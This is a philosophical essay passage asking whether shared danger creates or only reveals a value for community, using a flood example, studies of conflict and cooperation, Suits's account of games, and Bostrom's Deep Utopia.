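So danger probably does make people somewhat more cooperative with their own group, at least in many wars. Suppose a river floods a village. Neighbours who hardly know each other fill sandbags all night and cook for one another for a week. The council then builds a flood wall, and within two years the neighbours are back to just nodding at each other in the street. One of them, a retired teacher, says the week of the flood was the best of her life.

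She may always have valued community, which the flood brought about. She may value something more specific, namely community achieved against resistance. Or the value may have existed only in the relation between the villagers and the river. These possibilities roughly match, in that order, the claims of dependence, individuation and constitution about the writer and her editor.

If she always valued community, her behaviour could change a great deal while her values stayed the same. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, represent a person's preferences as the sum of her own payoff, a weight α times the payoff to a member of her group, and another weight times the payoff to an outsider. Suppose the teacher's α is 0.5 and an evening of helping lowers her own payoff by 1. In an ordinary week her help is worth 1.5 to a neighbour,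 which she weights to 0.75, less than the 1 she would lose, so she stays at home. During the flood it is worth 4 to him, which she weights to 2, so she goes out.

The same arithmetic shows how hardship can reduce cooperation. If the water also threatens her own house, she might lose 4 by spending the evening away, so she stays at home again. In a famine, a neighbour needs bread more than usual, but so does the person who might share it.

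Böhm and colleagues think it is quite well established that conflict makes people behave more generously towards their own group, but much less clear that it changes their preferences. Bauer and colleagues lean towards explaining the behaviour by a change in preferences or in how closely people follow social norms, because the differences appear in anonymous games long after the war. If they are right, hardship may create concern for the community as well as opportunities to act on it. People who grow up in safety would then never have formed that concern, so they would not have lost it.

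To tell the three descriptions apart, researchers could offer the villagers different substitutes and follow them for several years:

| What happens after the flood | She values community | She values community against resistance | The value lay only in the relation to the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly shared dinners | She is content | She still misses the flood week | The dinners don't restore the value |
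| Neighbours rebuild the village hall by hand | She is content | She is content | The hall doesn't restore the value |
| Nothing | She misses her neighbours | She misses working with them | She has nothing left to miss |

The bottom right cell is a problem for Tyre's suggestion, because if the value ended when the wall went up, the quiet street can't fail to satisfy it. But the teacher still misses that week now that the danger has passed, as the soldiers missed the war, so she must have kept some value from it.

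A defender could reply that she came away wanting to stand in that relation again. That is plausible, but then the relation is something she herself values. She cares about people working together against something, which is the description in the middle column.

The other two are harder to separate. A Commonweal review of *Tribe* objects that some communities thrive without danger, and gives the example of a Trappistine abbey where the reviewer's sister-in-law has lived for half a century. The abbey shows that community can exist without a disaster, but not that it can exist without resistance, because the nuns accept a demanding rule of life, and that difficulty may be part of what holds them together.

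### When the obstacle is part of the point

Game players often want difficulties, even though people normally want them out of their way. In *The Grasshopper*, the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

In Suits's fuller definition, a player aims at a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways to achieve this, such as carrying the ball there by hand. The player accepts the rules only because they make the activity possible, an acceptance Suits called the lusory attitude. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), he says that we would normally think it irrational to add needless obstacles, but that a game depends on them.

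If a stranger tries to help a golfer by dropping her ball in the hole, he removes an obstacle but spoils her game. We can explain her annoyance without saying that the golf course holds part of her value. She wanted to get the ball into the hole with a club, so the constraint is part of what she wanted. On the target view, playing golf is one of her aims.

A chess player who wants a good game may look for a stronger opponent when she starts winning too easily, whereas a generator's training objective does not reward finding a better discriminator.

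Unlike people playing a game, the villagers filled sandbags because they wanted dry houses, and they would have used a powerful pump at once if someone had brought one. Refusing the pump to preserve the atmosphere would have put other people's homes at risk. So Suits shows that someone can value community against resistance, but not that the villagers valued it during the flood. The teacher may have learned to value it only when she looked back on the week.

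### Keeping the community without the flood

Tyre suggests that people could "goal factor" scarcity and death, which means working out what good they do and finding another way to get it, so he doesn't think we need to bring the danger back. He expects a superintelligence could manage this. Some of it may be possible already. In a laboratory experiment, *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, members of groups attacked by another group cooperated more among themselves than people in a control condition. Their cooperation also held up over time, while it declined in the control condition. This happened without any deaths, although the experiment still gave people an enemy.

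If an alternative satisfied the teacher completely, that would be more evidence that the value doesn't lie in the relation to the river. What would satisfy her depends on what she misses, and the hardest thing to replace may be that her neighbours actually needed her.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers an extreme case of this problem, in which people have developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well, and human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs, from deep redundancy, in which even self-improvement takes no effort. For example, tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and machines could edit new skills into their brains.

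One of Bostrom's answers is "artificial purpose", in which AI designs engaging challenges for people. Suits gave games a central place in his Utopia. Either proposal might satisfy the teacher if she wants company and a hard task, but not if she wants her effort to make a difference that nothing else could make. The machines could stage a flood, but she would have to believe it was real for it to satisfy her, and that would put her in much the same position as someone in Nozick's experience machine.

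Bostrom also suggests that immense pleasure and beauty could make up for a loss of meaning. That may be true, but he is then conceding that there is a loss, and Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning. Bostrom's other reply is that a person's life can have meaning if she loves and appreciates what is good, even if she produces none of it. This reply helps someone who wants a meaningful life in general more than it helps a woman who wants to be useful to her neighbours.

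People could still be useful in some ways even in Bostrom's world. A boy may want his grandmother to read to him even though a machine would do all the voices better, and as long as he wants her in particular, no machine can make her redundant. But such attachments usually take years to form, whereas the flood made strangers matter to each other in one night.
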